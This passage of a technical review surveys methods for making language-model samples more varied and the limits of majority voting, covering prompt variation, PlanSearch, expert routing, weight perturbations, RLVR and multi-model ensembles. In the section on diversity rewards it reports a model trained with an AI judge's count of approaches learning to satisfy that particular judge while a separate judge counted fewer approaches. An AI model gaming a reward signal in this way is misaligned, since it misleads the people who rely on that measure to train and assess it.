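| Role | 82.6% |
| Instruction | 89.9% |
| Jabberwocky | 81.6% |

Only the instructions made a clear difference. They may have done better than the roles because many of them ask for a different kind of program, while the roles describe a personality.

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM Inference*, reported a much larger effect on HumanEval. With ten samples from GPT-3.5-turbo, coverage was 20.5% without added text and about 31% with it. The 20.5% baseline is hard to believe, because the best Codex model had solved 37.7% of the same problems with a single sample in 2021. Something other than a lack of variety, such as wrongly formatted answers, probably lowered it, and the added text may have helped by fixing that problem.

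A further experiment varied how closely the added text related to the problem. GPT-4o-mini wrote 40 solutions with each of five kinds of text: baking tips, general advice on studying or problem solving, ideas for solving the actual problem, a paraphrase of the problem, and an exact copy of it. The ideas for solving the problem worked best. Baking tips and exact copies didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

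With 100 samples, hints of this kind raised coverage on all three benchmarks in the next table. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the solutions, and the rows differ in which model wrote the hints.

| Source of hints | MMLU-Pro | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 78.5% | 73% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.0% | 74% | 94.5% |
| Four different models | 87.0% | 79% | 95.1% |

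The largest gain is on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Anything that spreads a model's answers across more of the options raises coverage there, even if it doesn't help the model interpret the question. The MATH figures come from only 100 problems, so a difference of one percentage point represents a single problem.

Coverage also rose with the number of different hints and with the strength of the model that wrote them. The effect of model strength shows that hints do more than add variety, since a strong model's hint can contain the key step of the solution. With paraphrases, however, Kozodoi and colleagues found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, it made almost no difference whether Haiku or a larger model, Sonnet or Opus, had reworded them.

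The choice of temperature also makes these methods look better than they are. The main experiments used 0.6, and the earlier version used values between 0.2 and 0.6, although the best temperature for 100 samples is often higher. At 0.6, hints from GPT-3.5-turbo raised coverage on HumanEval by about 4%. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2 and took the best result for each method, hints were only 1.9% ahead of ordinary sampling and instructions were 3.9% ahead. Raising the temperature therefore gives some of the same benefit as varying the prompt.

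Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, but one test used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems from the APPS benchmark. The model reasoned step by step, and varying the prompt raised its coverage at 100 samples by up to 7.4%.

### The theorem behind DivSampling

Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that varied prompts reduce the failure rate by a factor that grows with the number of samples. The proof extends the inequality on mixed conditions from earlier. Let f_j be the probability that a sample from prompt j fails on a given problem. If each of K samples uses its own prompt, the probability that all of them fail is f_1 × f_2 × … × f_K. This is never larger than

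(f_1^K + f_2^K + … + f_K^K) / K,

which is the failure probability for someone who picks one of the K prompts at random and uses it for every sample.

To find how much larger the second quantity is, let q_j = log f_j, let q̄ be the average of the q_j, and let x_j = K(q_j − q̄). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the average of exp(x_j). Since the x_j sum to zero, this equals 1 plus the average of exp(x_j) − x_j − 1. Each term in that average is at least the smaller of x_j²/4 and |x_j|/2. If f_j differs between prompts, the nonzero x_j grow in size in proportion to K, so the ratio also grows with K.

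The theorem assumes that the prompts' failure rates differ by at least some minimum amount on every problem. It also assumes that, on average over problems, K samples from one randomly chosen new prompt fail at most slightly more often than K samples from the original prompt. Under these assumptions, the failure rate with varied prompts is at most the original failure rate divided by a factor C_K, which increases with K.

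The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose that on some problem half the prompts fail 80% of the time and the other half fail 95% of the time.

| Probability that all samples fail | 10 samples | 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each kind of prompt | 25% | 0.4% |
| One prompt, picked at random | 35% | 6.4% |
| The better prompt only | 11% | 0.01% |

With ten samples, a prompt picked at random fails 1.4 times as often as the mixture, and with 40 it fails about 16 times as often, as the theorem predicts. But if the original prompt was one of the better ones, the mixture fails about 30 times as often as the original with 40 samples. The assumption is about an average over problems, so help on one problem can offset harm on another. With many samples, though, nearly all failures come from the hardest problems, so the new prompts must do no harm on those.

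The effect of paraphrasing the question or varying the prompt depends on the prompts used. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, switching to a single paraphrase lowered voting accuracy by four points. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, such as baking tips, can also lower coverage.

The first assumption fails on any problem that no prompt can solve, because every prompt then has a failure rate of 100%. The later version of the theorem allows for this by separating out the problems that stay unsolved however many samples the model draws, and applying the growing factor only to the remaining failures.

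### Planning in words before writing code

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, vary the plan for a program. Their first experiment used 75 contest problems that GPT-4o-mini solved some of the time. For each problem, the model wrote five solution sketches in plain language and then 25 programs from each sketch. The success rate for each sketch was usually close to either 0% or 100%. More programs from a bad sketch will therefore mostly fail, so it is better to use the samples to try more sketches.

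To produce different sketches, their method, PlanSearch, first has the model write three to six observations about the problem. The software forms every combination of at most two of them, including the empty one, so four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 combinations. The model derives further observations from each combination, and the software combines these in the same way. For each new combination, the model describes a solution in words, then assumes it is wrong, criticizes it and proposes another. Finally, the model turns every solution into pseudocode and then into Python. Some observations may be false, but this does no harm as long as others lead to a working idea. This process yields about 300 to 400 programs per problem.

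The table shows coverage on recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | 1 ordinary sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 PlanSearch samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gain, even though its success rate with a single sample was lower under PlanSearch than under ordinary sampling, so the gain must come from the variety of its programs. Across models and methods, the gain from drawing 200 samples was strongly correlated with how often GPT-4o-mini judged that two programs used different ideas.

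However, the model wrote the ordinary samples directly as code. A simpler method, in which the model describes one solution in words and then implements it, covered 70.2% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from stating an idea before coding, and the rest from the search over observations. PlanSearch also uses more compute per program because it writes so much text before the code. Wang, Cassano and colleagues report that it still covers more problems than ordinary sampling with the same total compute, if that total is large enough.

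With o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the table, PlanSearch added just half a point. A score of 90.8% left little room for improvement, but reasoning models also consider several ideas before they answer, which may make a separate search for plans less useful. The experiment by Wu, Bai and colleagues supports this explanation, since outlines had a small effect on Qwen3-4B, which also reasons at length.

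### Asking for several answers at once

A prompt can also ask for a list of different answers. In verbalized sampling, the model writes several answers, each with a probability, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. It presents the method as a remedy for "typicality bias". In its account, the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, which teaches the model to give the most typical answer every time.

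The probabilities may matter less than the request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for many answers, on questions with many valid answers. The reported coverage seems to be the share of valid answers the model lists, since every method starts at 6.09% with one answer. With up to 100 answers, coverage under the plain request was 92.4% for Llama 8B and 92.8% for GPT-4o, compared with 89.3% and 77.6% under the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The verbalized-sampling prompt puts its request in the system message, which holds the general instructions for a conversation. A plain request placed there did even worse, so the low scores come mainly from the placement.

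Listing works best when answers are short, as in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues on Hacker News users. A mathematics problem needs a full solution for each answer, and solutions written one after another in the same text can share a mistake. Naik and colleagues found some shared mistakes on AQuA when they put all the approaches into one prompt.

### Paraphrases compared with repeated sampling on newer models

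Kozodoi and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: MMLU, a version of it in 14 languages (MMMLU), MMMU (questions with images), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), MATH500, and movie reviews to classify as positive or negative. They compared three ways of getting several answers to vote on. The model answered paraphrases it had written in one extra call, copies of the question with random misspellings, or the same question repeatedly.

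| Method | Average gain over one answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 points | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| Misspellings | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| Same question repeated | 0.9 points | 0.0 to 1.8 |

Paraphrasing the question beat repeating it on five of the six benchmarks. Including the cost of writing the paraphrases, it gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as repetition, and 1.9 times as much per extra call. For questions with images, paraphrasing the text did slightly better than rotating the image or changing its brightness and contrast. Changing both the text and the image did worse than generating a single answer.

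The comparison with repetition is uneven because the two methods could use different numbers of answers. Kozodoi and colleagues chose between two, four and six answers separately for each method and benchmark, using other questions. On MMMLU, where paraphrasing had one of its largest leads, the comparison was between six paraphrases and two repetitions. If each answer is right with probability p, a vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is right with probability p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as a single answer. (An appendix suggests that the vote may have included a third answer.) On MATH500, the other benchmark with a large lead, repetition nearly caught up when it had ten samples.

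In one of the paper's examples, the question is just the words "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four possible endings. The model chose the wrong ending for the original and for two paraphrases, but the right one for two paraphrases that asked explicitly about the amount sold domestically. The paper reports a three-to-two vote for the right answer, but the predictions it lists give a three-to-two vote for the wrong one, so paraphrasing added the right answer to the candidates but did not make it the majority choice.

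The main results are also voting accuracies, and the effect on coverage could be different. For instance, misspellings caused more disagreement among the answers than paraphrases did, so they might produce more correct answers that lose the vote.

Stronger models benefited less. On MMMLU, paraphrases raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 points for Sonnet and 0.25 points for Opus, which is one question out of 400. Misspellings lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points. Haiku with paraphrases reached 82.5%, still below the 85.5% that Sonnet achieved with one answer. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend starting with four paraphrases, mainly for tasks on which a model scores between 40% and 80%, and note that a gain of one or two points may not justify two to six times the cost.

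## Can the model itself be changed to give more varied samples?

Temperature takes effect after the network has computed its scores for the next token. People who run open-weight models can also add randomness inside the network, train a model to give more varied answers, or draw the samples from several models.

### Choosing some of the experts at random

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. A router computes a score for every expert from the layer's input h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs the k most probable experts and combines their outputs:

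output = Σ_i w_i E_i(h), with w_i = p_i / Σ_j p_j,

where E_i(h) is the output of expert i, p_i is its probability, and both sums run over the k chosen experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 of them for each token. The choice involves no randomness, so the same text always activates the same experts.

Expert-Sample, the routing method by Chen, Wang and colleagues mentioned in the first section, makes part of this choice random. The idea came from an experiment with fewer active experts. In five models, using half as many experts barely changed greedy accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and 120 AIME problems. But when two of these models wrote 64 samples per problem at temperature 0.7, using about half the experts clearly lowered pass@n. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that the top experts do the core reasoning and the lower-ranked ones provide variety.

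Another possible explanation for the result is that removing experts made the model worse at hard problems. This would barely affect greedy accuracy, which depends on problems where the model's first choice is already right, but it would lower pass@n with many samples, which depends mostly on harder problems.

The router's probabilities also suggested which experts to vary. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they fall by more than 3.9 percentage points between the first and fifth experts, but by less than 1.5 points between the fifth and the thirty-second. The router therefore has little preference among the lower-ranked experts. For this model, Expert-Sample works as follows:

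1. It always keeps the five top-ranked experts.
2. It fills the other three places at random from the experts ranked 6 to 32, favoring those with higher scores.
3. It combines all eight outputs using the router's original probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1.

There are 2,925 ways to choose three experts from 27, and the software makes a new choice for every token in every layer. Because the method keeps the original probabilities, a low-ranked expert has only a small influence on the result. The method needs no training, changes the generation speed by less than 1%, and works alongside ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7.

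One test of whether this harms performance on easy problems used the AIME problems that a model had solved in at least four of five ordinary attempts. Raising the temperature to 1.3 lowered the success rate on them by 2.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.1% for the smaller Ling-Lite-1.5. Expert-Sample lowered it by 0.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and not at all for Ling-Lite-1.5.

They also tested problems on which 32 ordinary samples had all failed. With 32 new samples, Expert-Sample solved 4 of 13 such problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the high temperature solved one. For Ling-Lite-1.5, Expert-Sample solved 6 of 47. The paper calls these problems "previously impossible", but ordinary sampling might have solved some of them on a second try. If each sample has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 32 samples will all fail about 52% of the time, and another 32 will include a success 48% of the time. The comparison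 with the high temperature is fairer, but the difference is only three problems, and a temperature between 0.7 and 1.3 might have done better.

Across four models and three benchmarks, Expert-Sample raised pass@64 by an average of 4.3 points over ordinary sampling. The rise in coverage on GPQA-Diamond reported earlier, from 85.4% to 91.9%, is 13 more questions out of 198. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions have four options and 32 random guesses would include the correct answer to almost every question. The AIME results are stronger evidence, since 32 random guesses would include the correct answer to a question only about 3% of the time.

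### Random changes to the weights

Another way to vary a model is to change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) create up to 5,000 slightly different versions of a model by adding a small random number to every weight. They score each version on a small set of problems with known answers and keep the best 50. To answer a new question, they run each of the 50 versions greedily and return the most common answer.

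This did about as well as standard reinforcement learning in most of their tests. In larger models, a higher share of random changes improved performance on a given task. A version that improved on one task often got worse on others, which Gan and Isola interpret as evidence that many different specialists surround the original model. However, coverage within a benchmark requires versions that solve different problems in that benchmark, and a version that is better at chemistry and worse at mathematics doesn't necessarily solve different mathematics problems from the others.

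Some of the improvement was also superficial. On GSM8K, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy to 86.7%. About 19 points of the gain came from questions the original model had answered correctly but in a format the checker rejected, and about 12 points from questions it had answered wrongly.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that similar gains don't require changing the weights at all. They left the model alone and gave each version a fixed random bias for every token in the vocabulary:

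new probability of token v ∝ (original probability of v) × exp(σ ε_v),

where ε_v is a random number drawn once per version and σ sets the strength. One version might always lean towards "therefore" and another towards "so". Temperature sampling, by contrast, makes a fresh random choice at every token. The table shows accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 answers per question in every voting method.

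| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 66.6% | 63.3% | 38.0% |
| Random weights, vote | 91.7% | 80.7% | 48.3% |
| Random token biases, vote | 90.7% | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary sampling at T = 0.7, vote | 92.1% | 77.7% | 49.8% |

Ordinary sampling followed by a vote gives most of the gain without needing labeled problems to choose among versions. Choosing among versions mattered more on weaker models because it removed those that performed badly. These results are all voting accuracies, so neither paper shows that random weights cover more problems than ordinary samples do.

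### How rewarding correct answers can narrow the samples

Most reasoning models learn partly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more probable. In GRPO, a common version of this method, the strength of the push for each answer is

(reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

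If one of eight answers is right, it gets a push of about +2.6, and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of such groups contain a correct answer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems from which a model most needs to learn something new therefore usually give it no signal.

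Training can also take away methods the model already has. Suppose method A solves 70% of problems, method B solves the other 30%, and the model can't tell which one a problem needs. If it picks each method half the time, its single-attempt accuracy is 50%, and ten samples cover 99.9% of the problems. Rewarding correct answers favors method A because it succeeds more often. A model that always uses A scores 70% with one attempt, but it still covers only 70% with more samples.

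Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, they compared base models, which had only learned to continue text, with versions trained by RLVR. The trained versions were ahead with one or a few samples, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 samples. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

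Some of this could be because training usually makes a model's token choices less random, as a lower temperature would. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so temperature alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Were the base models only guessing?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* replies that many of the base models' successes come from flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When an answer counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained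 model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 samples. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

The reply also includes a theorem. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and incorrect reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the answers has correct reasoning and the group is large, GRPO's average push is

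(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rewarding only the final answer therefore favors correct reasoning on average. This applies to the problems used in training, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee better results on others. It also doesn't rule out losing a rare correct method while a common one gains.

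An AI judge decided which reasoning counted as correct, and the audit by Taşaltı and colleagues showed that the judge often accepted wrong answers. That leniency alone would credit the base model for its guesses and make the reported difference too small. But base models often write untidy answers, and a judge that marks them down for it could make the difference too large.

Yue and colleagues had also checked whether the base model's correct answers were guesses. Of the 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the count was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The trained models also lost their lead in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because a solution must pass a set of unit tests. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the base models' success on AIME with a thousand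 samples, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

Whether RLVR lowers coverage also seems to depend on the training problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training on only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on easier groups could lower it. This fits the example with methods A and B, since more practice on problems that A already solves mainly teaches the model to use A. The paper also reports that trained models solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 samples, but this is less convincing because another 256 base samples might have solved some of them too.

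Coverage does not always fall under ordinary training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage with 256 samples from 94.5% to 96.9%.

### Training for coverage or diversity

One way to avoid the loss is to reward coverage directly. Ordinary training aims to increase p, the success rate of a single attempt. If the aim is pass@k instead, the benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is

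k(1 − p)^(k−1).

With k = 10, this is about 9.1 for a problem with p = 0.01 and 0.02 for one with p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and gives almost no weight to problems that ten samples already solve. The model still can't learn from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* proposes an ordered sequence of training problems to overcome this. The more modest method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and tries to protect the model's ability to solve those that take it repeated attempts. This preserves existing coverage but doesn't find solutions that the base model lacks.

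A smaller model can gain new solutions through distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B covered more problems than its base model at every number of samples they compared.

Other methods reward differences between answers. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems with plain GRPO and with several such methods. DQO rewards answers whose embeddings differ. DIVER, the method from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, rewards differences in wording or in the equations used. The method in the last row uses an AI judge's count of different approaches as the reward. The table gives pass@k on OlympiadBench. Its last column gives the average number of different approaches GPT-5.2 counted among 16 correct solutions to a problem from MATH.

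| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| Judge's count of approaches | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 |

GRPO raised coverage by about four points even though the number of approaches fell. These results are compatible because Lee and colleagues counted approaches only on problems where every version of the model had produced at least 16 correct solutions, so the lost approaches weren't needed for coverage there. Thirty-two samples is also fewer than base models needed to overtake trained ones in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons.

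None of the diversity rewards kept the range of approaches at the base model's level. With DIVER's reward for varied wording, about 81% of the increase in measured diversity later in training came from solutions that described the same approach in different words.

The judge's reward was meant to prevent this. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct answers to each problem by approach, and each answer in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. The bonuses for eight correct answers would total 8/√8, or about 2.8, if they all used one approach, and 8/√2, or about 5.7, if they were split evenly among four.

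The model learned to satisfy the Qwen judge in particular. During training, the number of approaches that judge counted fell by 18%, from 2.03 to 1.66. The number counted by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, fell by 38%, from 2.30 to 1.43. With two other formulas for the bonus, GPT-5.2 also counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training and fewer afterwards. With all three formulas, GPT-5.2 counted fewer approaches than after plain GRPO, although pass@32 was about the same or slightly higher.

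Training can narrow a model's samples more when there is no answer key. Some methods keep training a model on new questions by rewarding answers that agree with the majority of its own samples, which reinforces a common answer whether it is right or wrong. *TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model to score the answers and regularly corrects it on problems with known answers. With this method, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42.3% to 65.8% and its pass@8 stayed high, while methods based on the model's own judgments lost diversity.

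### Drawing from several models

Using several models avoids having to make a single model more varied. As with mixed prompts, the gain in coverage depends on how often they fail together. If two models each fail with probability q and their errors have correlation φ, both fail with probability

q² + φq(1 − q).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models had to decide for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models were wrong 32% of the time on average, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of samples, applied to models instead of repeated attempts, gives

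9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

so the nine votes carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never bring this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the vote did worse than the best model.

The limit of about two votes applies to averages and is informative about voting, but it does not limit coverage. Two typical models from this group would cover about 81% of the pairs, compared with 68% for one model and 89% for two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, so together they covered 94.9%. This shows how much coverage can grow while the vote hardly improves, although 94.9% is unimpressive for a question with three possible answers, since nine random guesses would cover 97%.

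Later studies found that the correlation depends on which models are combined. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels, and estimated that their 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If each model fails on 30% of items, these figures imply that at least one of two models is right on about 80% of items when both come from the same family, and on about 84% when they come from different families.

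Retraining the same model also seems to give less variety than switching to another one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. The study's main group of ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, lower than Kohli's, and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

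Letting copies of one model discuss a problem can reduce variety further. In Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B first answered mathematics problems separately and then revised their answers. The team had the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers per problem when the copies could read each other's answers, and about 6 when each copy saw only its own earlier answer. Much of that extra variety consisted of different wrong answers, because the correlation between the copies' errors still limited the team to the equivalent of a small number of independent copies. Of the arrangements tested, only mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models avoided this kind of limit.

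The three studies of judges measured how models evaluate or classify text, and the correlations could differ when models write full solutions to hard problems. A developer can check this by running each model on problems with known answers and counting how many each one solves that the others miss. A weaker model is worth adding if it solves enough of those problems to make up for taking fewer samples from the stronger one.

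## How far does voting among the samples go?

Majority voting needs only the final answers of the samples. The most common answer wins even without a majority, so 30% of the votes is enough if every other answer has fewer.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the voting procedure. Software extracts the final answer from each sample, usually by looking for a format the prompt asked for, such as a box around the result. It drops samples with no readable answer, then counts the votes. Rules fixed in advance settle ties and cover the case where no sample has a readable answer.

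The software also has to recognize when two answers are the same. If it counts 0.5 and 1/2 separately, a correct answer can lose to a wrong one that appears in fewer samples. Extraction can also produce answers that the model never gave. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Only four remained after Althoubi excluded the responses that matched none of the options.

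### The vote settles on the most common answer

As the number of samples grows, the share with each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Dufour and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly this happens. Suppose the model can give m different answers, and the most common one is ahead of the next by a margin γ in probability. Then n votes return the most common answer with probability at least

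1 − (m − 1) e^(−nγ²/2).

The proof uses the lead of the most common answer over one rival. Each new sample changes this lead by +1, 0 or −1, and by at least γ on average. By a standard inequality, the chance that the lead has disappeared after n samples is at most e^(−nγ²/2). Summing this over the m − 1 rivals gives the bound.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. Otherwise it gives some other wrong answer, different each time.

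| Samples | Correct answer is among them | Vote returns the correct answer | Vote returns the common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 100% | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

Voting helps a little at first because the scattered answers stop winning. After that, the lead of the common wrong answer decides the outcome.

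If the wrong answers were spread across seven alternatives at 0.1 each, the same success rate of 0.3 would make a vote among 100 samples right more than 99% of the time. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that researchers therefore can't work out how accurate a vote would be just from a record of which samples were right or wrong. They also need to know how often the wrong answers coincide.

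### The modal ceiling

Across a benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* calls this share the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value. In Brown and colleagues' data, voting among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples levelled off at 87% on GSM8K, although the samples covered practically every problem. For the 70B model, it levelled off at 97%.

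The gap was wider in a public set of samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 256 for each MATH-500 problem. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time and the vote 45% of the time, while coverage was 88%. The vote barely improved after about 64 samples. More than half of the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer won with less than half the votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

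Brown and colleagues had reported the same plateau in 2024. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tested three selection methods, majority voting and two that use a reward model, and the one that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. On 128 problems, a hundred times as many samples solved about one more problem. That method's selection rate fell from about 49% to 42%.

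The model solves most of the newly covered problems in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, which is rarely enough for the correct answer to win a vote.

### Are a few dozen samples enough?

*When More Sampling Hurts* concludes that a vote settles within a few dozen samples. Its rule of thumb is that the number needed is on the order of

1 / Σ p(a)²,

where p(a) is the probability of answer a and the sum runs over all answers. This "effective number of answers" equals m if the model gives m answers equally often, and it had a median of about 13 in the MATH-500 data.

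The rule can fail badly on a single problem, because the number of samples a vote needs to settle depends on the margin between the top two answers. If a model gives one answer 51% of the time and another 49%, the effective number of answers is 2, but a vote among 50 samples returns the more common answer only about 56% of the time. Reaching 95% takes nearly 7,000 samples. A benchmark average can still level off early, because close votes settle on the correct answer about as often as on a wrong one, so the gains and losses from further sampling largely cancel.

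The claim fits the averages in several experiments. Brown and colleagues put the plateau at about 100 samples in one place and at several hundred in another. *Slim-SC* (2025) tested votes among up to 64 samples and found that the gains flattened, sooner on easier benchmarks. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B improved from 68% on AIME 2025 with one sample to 82% with 512. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, because the two figures don't show how much of the gain came from the first few dozen samples, and 14 points on this contest is about four problems. A few dozen samples are a sensible starting number for a benchmark, but they don't guarantee that the vote on any particular question has settled.

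### Why a vote needs more samples than a perfect scorer

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, compare voting with best-of-n. They define

Δ = p(correct answer) − p(most likely wrong answer),

where each p adds up the probabilities of all lines of reasoning that end in that answer. They assume that Δ is positive, so the model's most common answer is correct. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

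2 log(1/δ) / Δ² samples for voting, or 2 log(1/δ) / Δ samples for best-of-n.

They also show that voting with fewer than about 1/Δ² samples, or best-of-n with fewer than about 1/Δ, can fail on some problems with a probability that doesn't shrink as Δ does. For Δ = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formulas give about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-n.

The square in 1/Δ² appears because voting depends on the difference between two vote counts. After n samples, the correct answer leads by about nΔ votes, while chance shifts that lead by an amount proportional to √n. The lead is safe once nΔ is well above √n, so n must be well above 1/Δ². Dufour and colleagues' formula gives the same number when there is only one wrong answer. Best-of-n needs just one correct sample, and each sample is correct with probability at least Δ.

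The best-of-n figure assumes a scorer that gives its highest score only to the correct answer. Such a scorer chooses among samples as well as a perfect verifier. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption loses no generality, because the probability of each answer would itself be such a score when Δ is positive. But a developer doesn't know these probabilities, and estimating them from samples is what a vote does.

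With such a scorer, the number of samples needed depends on the probability of the correct answer, and Δ is only a lower limit on that probability. If the correct answer has probability 0.45 and a wrong one 0.44, five samples contain the correct answer about 95% of the time. A vote would need roughly 24,000 samples to be as reliable. If Δ is negative, as in the example with 0.3 and 0.4, a large enough vote almost always returns the wrong answer, while a perfect scorer would succeed 97% of the time with ten samples.

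### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often

Althoubi tested whether wrong answers still differ from one another when a model reasons at length. Two Qwen3 models answered problems from five benchmarks eight times each, with their reasoning mode on and off. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the 8B model on MATH-500. The increase remained when only problems with at least two errors in each mode were counted.

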